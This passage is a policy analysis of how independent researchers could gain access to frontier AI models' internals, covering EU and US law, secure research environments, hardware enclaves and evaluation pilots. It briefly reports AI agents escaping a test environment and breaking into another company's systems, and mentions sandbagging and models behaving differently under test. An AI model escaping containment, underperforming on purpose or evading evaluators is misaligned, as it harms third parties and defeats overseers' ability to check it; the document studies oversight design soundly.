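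Standing accreditation would reduce this delay, much of which comes from checks unrelated to the particular model. Britain already accredits people and environments separately from projects. A panel for AI could vet researchers once every few years, approve the secure environment in advance, and let one project permit cover a series of checkpoints. The EU regulation sets a small precedent by letting public bodies state in an application how often they need updated data. Its permits can last up to ten years.

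Without such a provision, amendments could easily overwhelm the panel. In 2024, Findata approved 114 new permits and 183 amendments. If every new checkpoint required an amendment, an AI panel would spend most of its time reapproving the same research.

A permit for future models approves access to models nobody has seen yet. A later checkpoint might have dangerous abilities that the panel never considered, or a different architecture that the same activations would reveal. The permit could limit access in advance, for instance to reading a fixed number of layers, and require another review if the company reported a major change in capabilities. The company would have an incentive to report one whenever it wanted a delay, so the panel would need to check such reports quickly and let work continue on earlier checkpoints in the meantime.

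A small group with standing access would also get to every new model first, and might become careful not to offend the companies it depended on. Regularly admitting new applicants would reduce these problems, but each round would bring back some of the vetting delay.

### An application to study lying

The university team that wants to test a lie-detecting probe can justify access fairly easily. Its application would name three researchers and request six months of read access to activations at five layers of one unreleased checkpoint. To show why it needs this access, the team could cite the uneven results of probes on open models. It would promise to report any serious flaw to the panel before publishing.

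Suppose that one of the three, a doctoral student, moved to the country two years ago and is discussing an internship with a rival AI company. American rules would exclude the student because they had lived there for only 24 of the past 60 months, and would reject the whole project unless it benefited the company providing access. The British panel could approve the team, but the company could then refuse. EU rules would give the team the strongest claim to access, but quite possibly the longest wait. Under criteria written for AI, the student could keep working on open models until the internship question was settled, while the other two went ahead.

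EU access bodies must publish applications soon after receiving them. Under the same rule for AI models, an entry naming an unreleased checkpoint would reveal the company's next product. The register could list the company and the research question immediately and add the model after its release, or after a fixed period if the company never released it.

The checkpoint also has to exist when the permit arrives. Even if both remaining researchers already had accreditation, a decision would take nearly three months at Findata's median pace, and in that time the company might train the model further and delete the old version. The panel would need to have the company save a copy on the day the application came in. Storage is cheap, but if the company could refuse the project, it could also refuse to keep the copy.

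## Legal powers to require access from the company being studied

A statistics office is rarely the subject of the research it hosts. If economists use tax records to show that wages fell, the result may embarrass employers or ministers, but not the office that keeps the records. When an AI company gives researchers access to a model, they study the company's own product, and their findings could delay a launch or help someone sue. This gives the company a reason to refuse that a statistics office lacks. If applied to AI companies, the British rule that lets a data owner turn down an approved project would make refusing easy.

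Companies also have better reasons to object. Goyal and colleagues name trade secrets and privacy, and point out that people can use even API access to work out a model's characteristics, extract its training data or train imitations of it. It is hard to tell from outside whether a company is protecting its design or hiding a flaw, so somebody who doesn't work for the company has to see the evidence for its objection and decide.

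A law can give a regulator the right to inspect a company or give independent researchers the right to apply for access. A regulator mostly looks for breaches of the law and may keep its findings confidential, while researchers choose their own questions and publish the answers. The table shows who gets access under each set of rules.

| Rules | Who gets access | To what | What the company can do about it |
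|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 40(4) | Independent researchers whom a national regulator has vetted | Non-public data of very large platforms and search engines | Ask for changes, which the regulator decides on |
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | The European Commission and experts it appoints | Documents and the model itself, including weights | Comply or risk a fine |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Evaluators the company accepts | "Appropriate" access | Decline to sign |
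| California's SB 53 | Nobody | Published safety documents, and incident reports to the state | Not applicable |
| White House review framework | The US government | Models before release | Decline to take part |

### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act is the EU's law on online services such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. Like AI developers, the companies that run these services hold the data and are also what researchers want to study. According to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, access used to depend on platforms' voluntary initiatives, which limited what researchers could study. Article 40 covers services that the European Commission has designated as very large, which means they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

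Regulators can use Article 40 to demand data to check whether a company complies with the act. Researchers have their own access rights, and the European Commission (2025) describes two routes. One covers data already public on the service and is open to non-profit organisations as well as universities. Platforms vet the researchers on this route, and the Weizenbaum Institute reports that in the first year researchers met inconsistent application forms, stalling and poor data.

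The other route, Article 40(4), covers non-public data and is the closest precedent for access to AI models. National regulators called Digital Services Coordinators vet the researchers. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure, which has applied since October 2025.

Applicants must belong to a research organisation, declare that they are independent of commercial interests relevant to the project, and disclose their funding. They describe the data they want, show that they need it, and explain how they will protect it. They also promise to publish their results free of charge. The research must either help people understand systemic risks in the EU (such as harm to elections, public health or children) or assess how well the company reduces those risks.

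The coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base then has 80 working days to decide, or longer if it gives reasons. If it approves, it sends the company a "reasoned request" that sets the dates and means of access, and publishes an overview. The company doesn't take part in this decision, but the coordinator must consider its trade secrets and security when choosing the means of access.

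The company then has 15 days to ask for changes. Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, a law firm's copy of the article, gives the only two permitted grounds: the company doesn't have the data, or access would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, "in particular trade secrets". The company must also propose another way to provide access, so it can't simply refuse.

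The coordinator has 15 days to rule on the request. If the company claims a vulnerability, the coordinator considers whether the evidence supports the claim, how likely and how severe the harm would be, and whether the conditions of access already prevent that harm. The European Commission writes in the regulation's preamble that commercial considerations shouldn't automatically lead to refusal but may justify a more secure means of access.

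A company that still disagrees has five working days to propose mediation, which the coordinator can decline. If the coordinator accepts, the two sides have 20 working days from the proposal to appoint a mediator and start mediation, which may last another 40. The company pays for it. If they reach no agreement, the coordinator's decision stands, although either side can go to court at any point.

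If every step takes the maximum time allowed, the process lasts about 33 weeks, or about 20 without mediation, not counting extensions, public holidays or litigation. That is slow by the standards of AI development, but the company can't prolong it indefinitely by negotiating, as it could under a voluntary arrangement.

Two less prominent rules in the regulation would also help people who study models. One requires companies to publish a catalogue of the data they hold, and researchers can also request data it omits. An AI equivalent might list the checkpoints a company has kept, since researchers can't apply for a checkpoint they don't know exists. The other rule is that companies shouldn't restrict the software researchers use for analysis, unless the coordinator has made the restriction a condition of access. A team with its own code for training probes would need the same freedom.

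### Requests and penalties so far

Researchers have barely used Article 40(4) yet. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports 49 applications by 19 May 2026, mostly for data from social media platforms. Applicants wanted to study topics such as illegal content, advertising and AI features. The coordinators were still assessing the applications, so the Commission reported no refusals.

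A Commission official told the news service MLex that no researcher had obtained access by then (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). The procedure had been running for nearly seven months, well over 80 working days, though many applicants may have filed late. At least one applicant obtained access over the summer. In September, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reported that AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit, was using vetted access to investigate Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of search results. AlgorithmWatch wants to know whether these summaries undermine media pluralism by taking clicks away from news sites.

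Coordinators decide on applications, but only the Commission can punish a very large platform that withholds the data. So far it has acted over access to public data, opening several proceedings, accepting commitments from the marketplace AliExpress, and fining the social network X €120 million in December 2025. That fine also covered misleading verification badges and a deficient advertising archive, so it is weak evidence of how large a fine for keeping researchers out would be on its own.

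Whether a company can refuse access to protect its trade secrets is the question that matters most for AI, and it is still untested. A company will presumably take a coordinator to court over this eventually, and AI developers should probably watch that case closely.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

Article 40 will soon apply to a frontier developer. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to receive such a designation, according to *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026). OpenAI had four months to comply, so researchers can't invoke the article against it before January 2027. OpenAI reports under the act through an Irish company, so Coimisiún na Meán would presumably decide on researchers' applications.

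How much of ChatGPT the designation covers is unclear. It rests on the search function, which has about 159 million users in the EU. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reads it as covering the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information and leaving out the part that talks. Vermeulen and Lemoine think it may reach further. The act makes a company assess risks from its service and "related systems", and they argue that the chat function could count as one. Even if it doesn't, they expect the risk assessment to cover how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources, which depends on the design of the model. (They had been proposing this designation since 2023.)

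Even if they are right, a researcher who wanted the model's internals would still have to show that these are "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that neither the act nor the delegated regulation defines the word, and that platforms have used the gap to narrow it to aggregated, anonymised, predefined datasets. The examples in the delegated regulation are much broader, and include records of what users saw, data on content moderation systems, and results from testing new features before deployment. The European Commission also says there that the kinds of data researchers can request may change. Weights are data in the ordinary sense, but they don't resemble any of the listed examples.

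Activations raise a different problem, because a model computes them afresh for every prompt and a company has no general reason to keep them. The company could truthfully say that the activations a researcher wants don't exist, which the regulation gives as an example of a good reason for not providing data. A coordinator might reply that the company can produce them in seconds by running the model. But Article 40 gives access to data a company has, and a court might not accept that this includes running new experiments on request.

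Access to an unreleased checkpoint would be even harder to justify, because the applicant would have to connect it to a systemic risk in the EU when nobody there has used it. A request for OpenAI's own test results on how a new version of ChatGPT's search cites medical sources would probably have a better chance. For now, Article 40 looks useful for studying ChatGPT's effects on its users, but much less useful for studying how the model works.

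### The AI Act's power to inspect models

The EU AI Act can give the European Commission, rather than outside researchers, access to a model's internals. Article 91 lets the Commission demand a developer's technical documentation and other information it needs to check compliance. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may access and evaluate a general-purpose model if that information isn't enough to establish compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the act's scientific panel. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so its own independence is open to question. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out these evaluations.

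A request for access must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, as well as the fines for refusing. These fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, under Article 101. Before requesting access, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal tests and safeguards.

Article 92 mentions access through APIs or other technical means "including source code". This left a large gap, because the code that runs a model reveals little about what the model has learned. The Commission published a draft implementing regulation on 12 March 2026 to settle such details and adopted the final version on 20 July. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

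The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) explicitly includes model weights in the access the Commission can ask for. The Commission can also ask for access to the machines that host the model, and for the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. The access may include everything the company's employees have, and more. This amounts to AL3, the white-box level that Charnock and colleagues proposed. The company must ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation, and the Commission can have the company switch off logging of what the evaluators do.

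In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) welcomes these powers on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI. The response cites an evaluation of OpenAI's o3 in which METR, an independent evaluator, said its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging", meaning deliberate underperformance by the model. The response also supports the rule on logging, because a company that could watch the tests might adapt the model's behaviour to them.

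Uuk also asked for changes, and the Commission adopted only some of them. The table compares the main requests about evaluations and urgent measures with the final text.

| Future of Life Institute's request | Final regulation |
|---|---|
| Experts publicly declare their interests | Experts must make a declaration |
| Experts lose their appointment if they are no longer independent | The Commission may end the appointment |
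| Firm rules on recent ties to AI companies, after a transitional period | The Commission takes into account contracts over at least the previous 12 months |
| No jobs with AI companies for 12 months after an appointment | No such rule for evaluators |
| More time for complex or risky models | The Commission sets the time limit case by case |
| Versions of the model with and without safeguards | Not mentioned, but access may match that of employees |
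| Published summaries of findings | No such duty in the chapter on evaluations |
| Urgent measures also available after a case opens | Available before a case opens |

The chapter on evaluations does not require the Commission's own experts, who may have seen the weights, to report later jobs. This looks odd beside another part of the regulation, which lets a company facing a fine engage outside lawyers and technical experts to examine the Commission's confidential evidence. For three years after the investigation ends, those lawyers and experts must tell the Commission if they take a job with that company or a competitor.

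The urgent measures could matter more to a company than the fines. Before opening a case, the Commission may order a company not to put a model on the market if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the company broke the act. Delaying a major launch could easily cost more than €15 million.

It is less clear whether the Commission could demand a checkpoint that the company doesn't plan to release. The act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company could argue that this exclusion covers most of its checkpoints. The Commission could answer that it can't assess a released model properly without comparing it with earlier versions. The regulation entitles it to every element of the model needed for the evaluation.

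None of this gives independent researchers their own right of access. A university scientist can join the Commission's list of experts, but then works on the Commission's behalf, usually on a question the Commission has chosen, and has to keep the company's secrets. The scientific panel can send alerts to influence what the Commission investigates. A researcher outside the panel has to persuade one of its members, or someone at the AI Office, that a question is worth investigating.

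### What the code of practice promises evaluators

The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to involving outsiders routinely. Developers can sign it to show how they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to give external evaluators of their riskiest models "appropriate" access, information and time. The code also provides for some free access after release, including to versions with fewer safeguards. But evaluators apply to the company itself, which decides on their applications using criteria it has agreed to publish.

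Charnock and colleagues explain that the undefined word "appropriate" may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes", which could be very different things. Companies have commonly offered black-box access for a few days, so a signatory could cite its competitors' behavior as best practice. AEF-1, an industry standard for evaluations, has the same weakness because it requires "sufficient technical access".

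Charnock and colleagues propose matching the three phrases to their access levels. Black-box access (AL1) would count as best practice and might suit a minor update. Grey-box access (AL2) would be the state of the art, for a model with a significant jump in capabilities. White-box access (AL3) would be more innovative, for exceptional advances or when the decision to release depends on the result. Evaluators could then ask for a specific level of access, but this is the researchers' own reading of the phrases, and companies don't have to accept it.

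The implementing regulation may help outside researchers indirectly. The Commission has now listed weights and employee-level access as things an evaluation may need, so a company will find it harder to argue that such access is never appropriate. The company can still object that a university team, unlike the Commission, is not a public authority.

### The United States

American law gives independent researchers no comparable right. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, but it doesn't require them to give outside evaluators access.

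Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but the definition is narrow. Goyal and colleagues describe a case in which autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The law didn't require a report because it mainly covers death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. Outsiders investigated on terms they had agreed with OpenAI. Because even a break-in at another company can fall outside the reporting rules, researchers can't rely on those rules to learn which models most need studying.

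There is no federal access law either. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) dates from July 2026. Goyal and colleagues report that some proposed federal legislation would require audits of frontier companies, but an audit requirement would not by itself let researchers apply for access to study their own questions.

The federal government has arranged its own access to certain powerful models, which it reviews before release under a framework that resulted from an executive order of 2 June 2026. Participation is voluntary, and the framework is confidential. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials finished it by 1 August and previewed it with selected technology companies, largely leaving out smaller and open-source developers.

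Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than two dozen other groups wrote to the president on 9 September asking for it to be published. They accepted that some parts might need to stay secret, but wanted to see the standards, requirements and operational details. Without these, outsiders can't tell what the reviewers look at, whether they see any internals, or what happens if they find something wrong. Researchers also can't repeat a government test, because they don't know what it was.

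### Extending Article 40 to models

The EU already has most of what a right of access for AI researchers would require, but it is split between two laws. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets researchers choose their own questions and publish their findings, but it was written for platform records. Model weights are covered by the AI Act, whose access powers only the Commission and its experts can use. The obvious proposal is to apply Article 40's procedure to the kinds of access listed in the AI Act's implementing regulation.

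The wording would have to change to require a company to run its model on a researcher's prompts and provide the resulting activations. Otherwise, the company could reply that the data don't exist. The permitted purpose of the research would also have to be broader. A study of whether lie detectors work on frontier models may not concern a systemic risk from any particular service, but regulators could use it to decide whether to trust a company that relies on such a detector.

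The grounds for objection could stay as they are, although AI companies would use the security ground constantly. They could answer every application by saying that theft of a frontier model's weights would be a severe harm. But Article 40's test also covers how likely the harm is and whether the conditions of access prevent it, and requests differ a lot on both. Reading activations from five layers on the company's own machines carries far less risk of theft than receiving a copy of the weights. Judging these differences takes technical knowledge that a media regulator may not have. Coordinators can already consult experts who have no ties to the applicant or the company, but there are few such people in AI.

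Cost is a more serious objection for AI companies than for platforms. A platform can often answer a request by exporting records. Access to a model's internals may need engineers, a protected environment and expensive computing time throughout the project, and Charnock and colleagues warn that companies may lack staff who have set up such safeguards before. If fifty teams a year had an unconditional right to this access, some would do poor work at the company's expense. A coordinator could limit the number of projects, combine similar ones, or have applicants pay for computing. Even with a limit, the coordinator would choose the projects, whereas under a private agreement the company does.

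## Secure environments: analysis without taking the data or the weights away

If an AI company sends a copy of a model to researchers with an approved project, the model's security depends on how well they protect the copy. If the company keeps the model in its own environment, the researchers have to work through some kind of restricted interface, and the design of that interface largely determines what they can find out.

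"Secure enclave" can mean two things. One is a secure research environment, a room or computer system where approved people analyse material they can't take away. It protects the data from the researchers, but everyone has to trust whoever runs it. The other is a hardware enclave, a protected area of a processor that hides its contents from whoever operates the machine. An AI company that runs its model on its own servers doesn't need a hardware enclave to keep the weights from visitors. A hardware enclave is useful when the model runs on somebody else's machine, or when the visitors have their own secrets to protect.

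### Secure research environments

Accredited researchers log in to the ONS Secure Research Service from a safe room or over an approved connection from their institution. They get a desktop with statistical software but no internet access and no way to copy files out. They can see the records themselves, with names removed, so they can browse and graph the data and change their plan if they notice something odd. Staff check the results before releasing them.

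OpenSAFELY keeps researchers away from the records altogether. Teams at the University of Oxford and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine set it up in 2020 to study covid using the records of general practitioners (GPs) in England. A researcher first defines the patients and variables the study needs. The software uses that definition to generate dummy data, a table with the right columns and invented values. The researcher develops the analysis on the dummy data, then submits the code. The code runs on the real records in the data centres of the companies that already store them for GPs. After a check, the researcher receives tables and graphs. OpenSAFELY also publishes a log of the code that ran.

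The first OpenSAFELY study covered more than 17 million adults, and the researchers did not need to look at any patient's record. But researchers who can't see the records are slower to notice problems in the data. Someone using the ONS desktop can see at once that a clinic has entered weights in pounds, while an OpenSAFELY user gets a strange average and has to write more code to find out why.

### Downloaded data and UK Biobank

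Starting in 2012, UK Biobank, a charity that holds health data on 500,000 volunteers, let approved researchers download records in which codes replaced names. The researchers signed a contract to delete the records when their project ended. The charity opened an online platform in 2021 and made it the default in mid-2024. After that, with a few exceptions, researchers could download their own results but not the charity's files.

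On 14 April 2026, an anonymous researcher told UK Biobank that someone was offering its data on Xianyu, a Chinese consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff found more than 160 listings, according to the oversight committee report the charity published in June (UK Biobank, 2026). Most offered consulting or public statistics, but three appeared to offer participants' records, and one of those three described data on all 500,000 participants.

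The charity traced the data to approved projects at Chinese hospitals. One hospital said a postgraduate outside the project had used a colleague's login, and another blamed a temporary employee who had used a researcher's account. The third case is still unexplained, because the codes in the seller's screenshot came from one project and the dataset that investigators later obtained came from another. The charity believes that people modified the records before exporting them in all three cases. The platform blocked downloads of the original files but did not check whether "results" contained records of individual people.

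Ian Murray told Parliament on 23 April that the charity had paused access at the government's request. Murray (2026), *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons*, reports that the vendor believed nobody had bought the data. The charity also believes this, although a contractor working for it obtained an extract of participants' records linked to one listing. Much of the charity's account comes from the hospitals, and it can't verify what they said. An independent expert who advised the committee pointed out that the charity's own monitoring had missed every listing, so it might never have known about them without the tip-off.

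The pause stopped analyses that were already running and affected more than 28,000 researchers. UK Biobank's *UKB-RAP* notice announced a phased reopening from September, at first without any downloads of results, and a six-month extension for every project. Honest users therefore lost months of work because a single control was missing.

Closing the platform did not remove the copies that researchers had already downloaded. The committee wants the charity to get finished projects to confirm that they have deleted their copies, and to audit some of the answers. Researchers have also put participants' data online by accident. UK Biobank now scans for misplaced data every day, and it suspended a major US university because one researcher was careless.

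The same thing has already happened with model weights. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, according to the RUSI study by Hurel and colleagues. A stolen model is useful as soon as it runs, whereas someone who steals health records still has to work out whom they describe. Letting researchers download a closed frontier model is therefore a poor way to share it, even if they have passed every check.

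### How a hardware enclave works

Chip makers build a secret into each processor that supports enclaves. The chip derives a private key from this secret for signing messages, and the maker publishes a certificate so that anyone can check the signature. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a six-step process that lets two organisations use such a chip without showing each other their secrets.

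1. **Load.** One party starts the agreed software in an enclave. The chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory.
2. **Measure.** As the software loads, each layer computes a hash of the next one. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the code.
3. **Attest.** The chip signs a report of the fingerprints and sends it to both parties.
4. **Release.** Each party compares the report with the fingerprints it expects. If they all match, it sends in its data, or the key that decrypts data already stored there.
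5. **Compute.** The enclave runs the code that both parties approved.
6. **Return.** The agreed recipients get the results, the enclave shuts down, and the chip destroys the memory key.

The signature in the third step can be written as

σ = Sign(m, n, k)

where m is the set of fingerprints, n is a random number that the party checking the report has just supplied, and k is a public key that the enclave created when it started. Because n is new each time, nobody can pass off an old report as a current one. The parties use k to set up an encrypted connection, so their data can go only to the enclave that produced the report.

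A matching fingerprint is reassuring only if people know what code it belongs to. Trask and colleagues therefore want all software above the chip's own firmware to be built from public source code through a process anyone can repeat. If an auditor rebuilds the software and gets a different fingerprint, somebody has changed the software.

Each side still has to take some things on trust.

| Party | What it must still trust |
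|---|---|
| Both | The chip maker has protected its keys, its closed firmware is sound, and it won't collude with the machine's operator |
| Company | The approved code and its results don't give away the weights |
| Researchers | The company's code doesn't leak their prompts, and the model in the enclave is the one they were promised |

Researchers have found weaknesses in several generations of enclave hardware, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says it is unclear how well current versions resist attack.

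The last item in the table is easy to overlook. An enclave can compute a fingerprint of the weights it has loaded, but a match shows only that they are the same weights somebody fingerprinted earlier. Those could belong to a tamer model than the one customers use, so an enclave alone does not ensure that auditors know they are testing the correct weights, contrary to *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026). A supervisor could close part of this gap by collecting a fingerprint whenever a company saves a checkpoint or releases a model, but it would also need a way to check that the company fingerprinted the right weights.

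### OpenMined's pilots

OpenMined, a non-profit, has spent nearly a decade on PySyft, software that lets people analyse material they can't see. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, describe the basic workflow. A researcher studies a mock version of the hidden material and proposes code, the owner reads and approves it, and the researcher gets the answer. This is close to OpenSAFELY's method, which uses dummy data where PySyft uses the mock version. PySyft can run with or without a hardware enclave.

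| Pilot | Hidden material | What outsiders asked | Enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dailymotion, 2023 | Records of which videos the site recommended | Does the site favour suggestive videos? | No |
| EleutherAI | A language model's training data | Does it contain documents on three common laboratory organisms? | No |
| Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, 2024 | Public stand-ins for a model and a test | Can two organisations agree on an evaluation and run it? | Yes |
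| Google DeepMind with AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and unpublished test prompts | How does the model answer harmful requests? | Yes |

At Dailymotion, a French video site, the researchers found that the recommendation algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. Beers and Toner report that the researchers never saw the data, and that this avoided an extensive legal review.

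EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, hosted more than 200,000 documents for the second pilot, and the evaluator submitted a keyword search. According to OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data*, the search found 79% of the documents about one soil bacterium, and 79% of its hits were relevant. For a respiratory virus, it found 60% of the documents, but only 11% of its hits were relevant. OpenMined could calculate these figures because it knew which documents were relevant. In a real audit nobody would know this, so OpenMined advises evaluators to test their method elsewhere first.

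The 2024 pilot ran GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, on only five rows of a public biology dataset. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that writing, approving and running the evaluation took 28 minutes with everyone on one call. Most of that time was spent reaching agreement, while moving the files, running the code and returning the results took 71 seconds.

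In August 2026 two organisations used the method on real confidential material. AVERI, a non-profit that works on auditing AI companies, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with prompts that no model had processed before. Singapore's institute ran a separate test with its own prompts about harmful content. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) says that Google couldn't see the prompts and the evaluators couldn't see the weights. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* adds that Google couldn't see the responses either. AVERI graded the responses itself and gave Google a confidential report, but nobody published a score, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

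Keeping test prompts secret is valuable. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that it's hard to trust an evaluation fully when the evaluators have no privacy from the company. But the Gemini pilot, despite its sophisticated hardware, gave evaluators only black-box access, so nobody outside Google read the model's activations.

The pilot also fell short of its own design in ways that Trask and colleagues acknowledge. The design allowed Google to hide parts of its code as long as those parts used only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out. Rewriting Gemini to fit that list took too much engineering, so AVERI accepted some code that it couldn't inspect. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same fingerprint. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report, on Google's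 cloud. The usual argument for enclaves, that the cloud operator has no reason to cheat, is weaker when the operator also owns the model under test. Using a different cloud provider would be an obvious improvement, though Google would then have to trust a competitor's data centre with its weights.

Beers and Toner raise a more basic problem. In every deployment up to their paper, the owner could reject any question. They suggest legislation as a backstop. The software wouldn't have to change much, because PySyft runs code when the designated parties approve it, and a public supervisor could be one of those parties.

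### An interface to the internals

The most relevant design for research on activations is the "glass box" in *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper presented in 2026 at ICML, a machine learning conference. An enclave holds the model, a standard interface lets the evaluator request signals from inside it without revealing the raw parameters (the weights), and a controlled exit limits how much information leaves. The paper also describes three ways to divide the arrangement among parties, so that a company can choose one it trusts.

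The enclave technology is ready for production, according to the paper, but the interface is still a design that somebody has to build and test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a more general version of this gap between the auditing infrastructure that is possible and what exists.

Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has tested part of a similar design. Its proposed harness would let evaluators capture activations, push them in a chosen direction, compute gradients with respect to the input, and see which specialised parts of the model handle each token. The think tank ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, on eight graphics processors in an enclave, with an interpretability tool from the UK AI Security Institute attached. McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company Tinfoil supplied the enclave platform, report the timings.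 The table gives their detailed breakdown, in which the percentages for GLM-5.1 itself were slightly lower.

| Set-up | Enclave protection off | Enclave protection on | Added by the enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11% |
| Slower mode, no activations read | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33% |
| Slower mode, activations read | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38% |

Normally the software records the hundreds of instructions needed to produce a token and replays them in one go. The interpretability tool can't copy activations out of a replay, so it has the main processor issue each instruction separately. An enclave encrypts the traffic between the main processor and the graphics processors, which slows thousands of small messages more than one large one.

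McCann-Sayles and Verma emphasise the 33% to 38% that the enclave adds to the running time. But someone paying for the computing time would care more that reading activations inside an enclave takes nearly five times as long as ordinary use. Most of the extra time is unrelated to security, because the slower mode needed to read activations takes about three and a half times as long even without an enclave. McCann-Sayles and Verma think engineers could recover some of the time by slowing down only the layers a researcher is reading.

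A factor of five is tolerable for a few thousand prompts, but it would be a serious burden when training an NLA, the tool that turns activations into text, because that requires running the model over huge amounts of material. Training an NLA also requires the weights, so an interface built to hide the weights would have to offer this training as a special operation.

### Reading rooms

A supervised reading room needs far less new technology. Researchers go to a building that the company or a public body controls, leave their phones outside, and work at a terminal connected to the model while staff watch. Courts have long used something similar in patent disputes, where experts read a company's source code on a computer with no network connection. The American data centres where researchers analyse census records work on the same principle.

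Researchers in a reading room can decide what to try next based on what the terminal shows them. If the terminal gives full access, they can do almost anything a company employee could. They can also remember what they see, so vetting them matters more than vetting people who only send in code. Whoever runs the room can watch them work and learn what their tests are.

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, called on-site evaluation the preferred format but did not think it feasible yet. OpenAI has since had outside investigators on its premises. Beers and Toner list secure physical facilities among the things that make outside research hard to expand. Space is limited, and a team from Nairobi or São Paulo would have to pay to stay in San Francisco for weeks.

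### Comparing the designs

In the simplest arrangement, researchers send code to the company, which reads it and runs it on its own machines. MINT Research reports that Apollo Research wants evaluators to be able to test checkpoints from the middle of training, and thinks companies could start right away by running a fixed set of tests themselves. That would require few resources, but outsiders would have to trust the company about which model it ran.

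| Design | Cost | Speed | Scale | Freedom of enquiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code sent to the company | Computing and staff to read code | Slow if staff review every change | Many projects, if there are enough reviewers | Low |
| Enclave with code both sides approve | Also engineering and legal work, with about 5% to 11% more computing time | Slow, mostly because of approvals | One graphics processor in the Gemini pilot | Low, though tests can stay secret |
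| Glass box | An interface nobody has finished, and up to five times the computing time | Fast, if approval covers a set of operations | Eight graphics processors in Pour Demain's test | Whatever the interface offers |
| Reading room | Building, supervisors and travel | Fast at the desk, slow to get a place | A few teams at a time | High |

The speed and freedom ratings are rough judgements, since nobody has run the same study in all four. The figures for scale will probably improve soon. The largest models have to be spread over many machines, and Trask and colleagues plan to do this with encrypted connections. However, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warned in 2024 that larger clusters also create more ways for information to leak.

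### Exploratory work and pre-approved code

OpenSAFELY works well for epidemiology because epidemiologists can usually say in advance what they want to compare. Interpretability researchers often can't, because they look at an activation, see something unexpected, and write new code to find out what it is. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, for instance, tried more than one layer to find one where an NLA exposed the hidden motive.

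A team working on probes could easily try 40 combinations of layer, training data and threshold in a day. If each needed approval and took 28 minutes to review, as one agreement did in 2024, the reviews would take almost 19 hours. The reviewers would either become a bottleneck or stop reading carefully. This seems to be the most serious problem with copying OpenSAFELY for AI models, but there are a few ways to reduce it.

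Researchers could do most of their exploring on an open-weight model. It is a much better stand-in than dummy data because its activations are real and researchers can examine all of them. They could fix bugs, choose a method and have working code before they start on the closed model. They couldn't reuse a trained probe, though, because the direction that separates lies from honest answers in Llama means nothing in another model, whose activation vectors may not even have the same length. An open model may also lack the behaviour that makes the closed one worth studying, such as the ability to solve hard problems without writing out the reasoning.

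The other approach is to approve a person and a set of operations rather than each piece of code, as the ONS desktop already does. A researcher allowed to read five layers and train small classifiers on them could do so in any order, as often as necessary, within a session that the operator records. Somebody would still have to limit how much information a researcher takes away in total, since many harmless-looking requests can add up to a harmful one.

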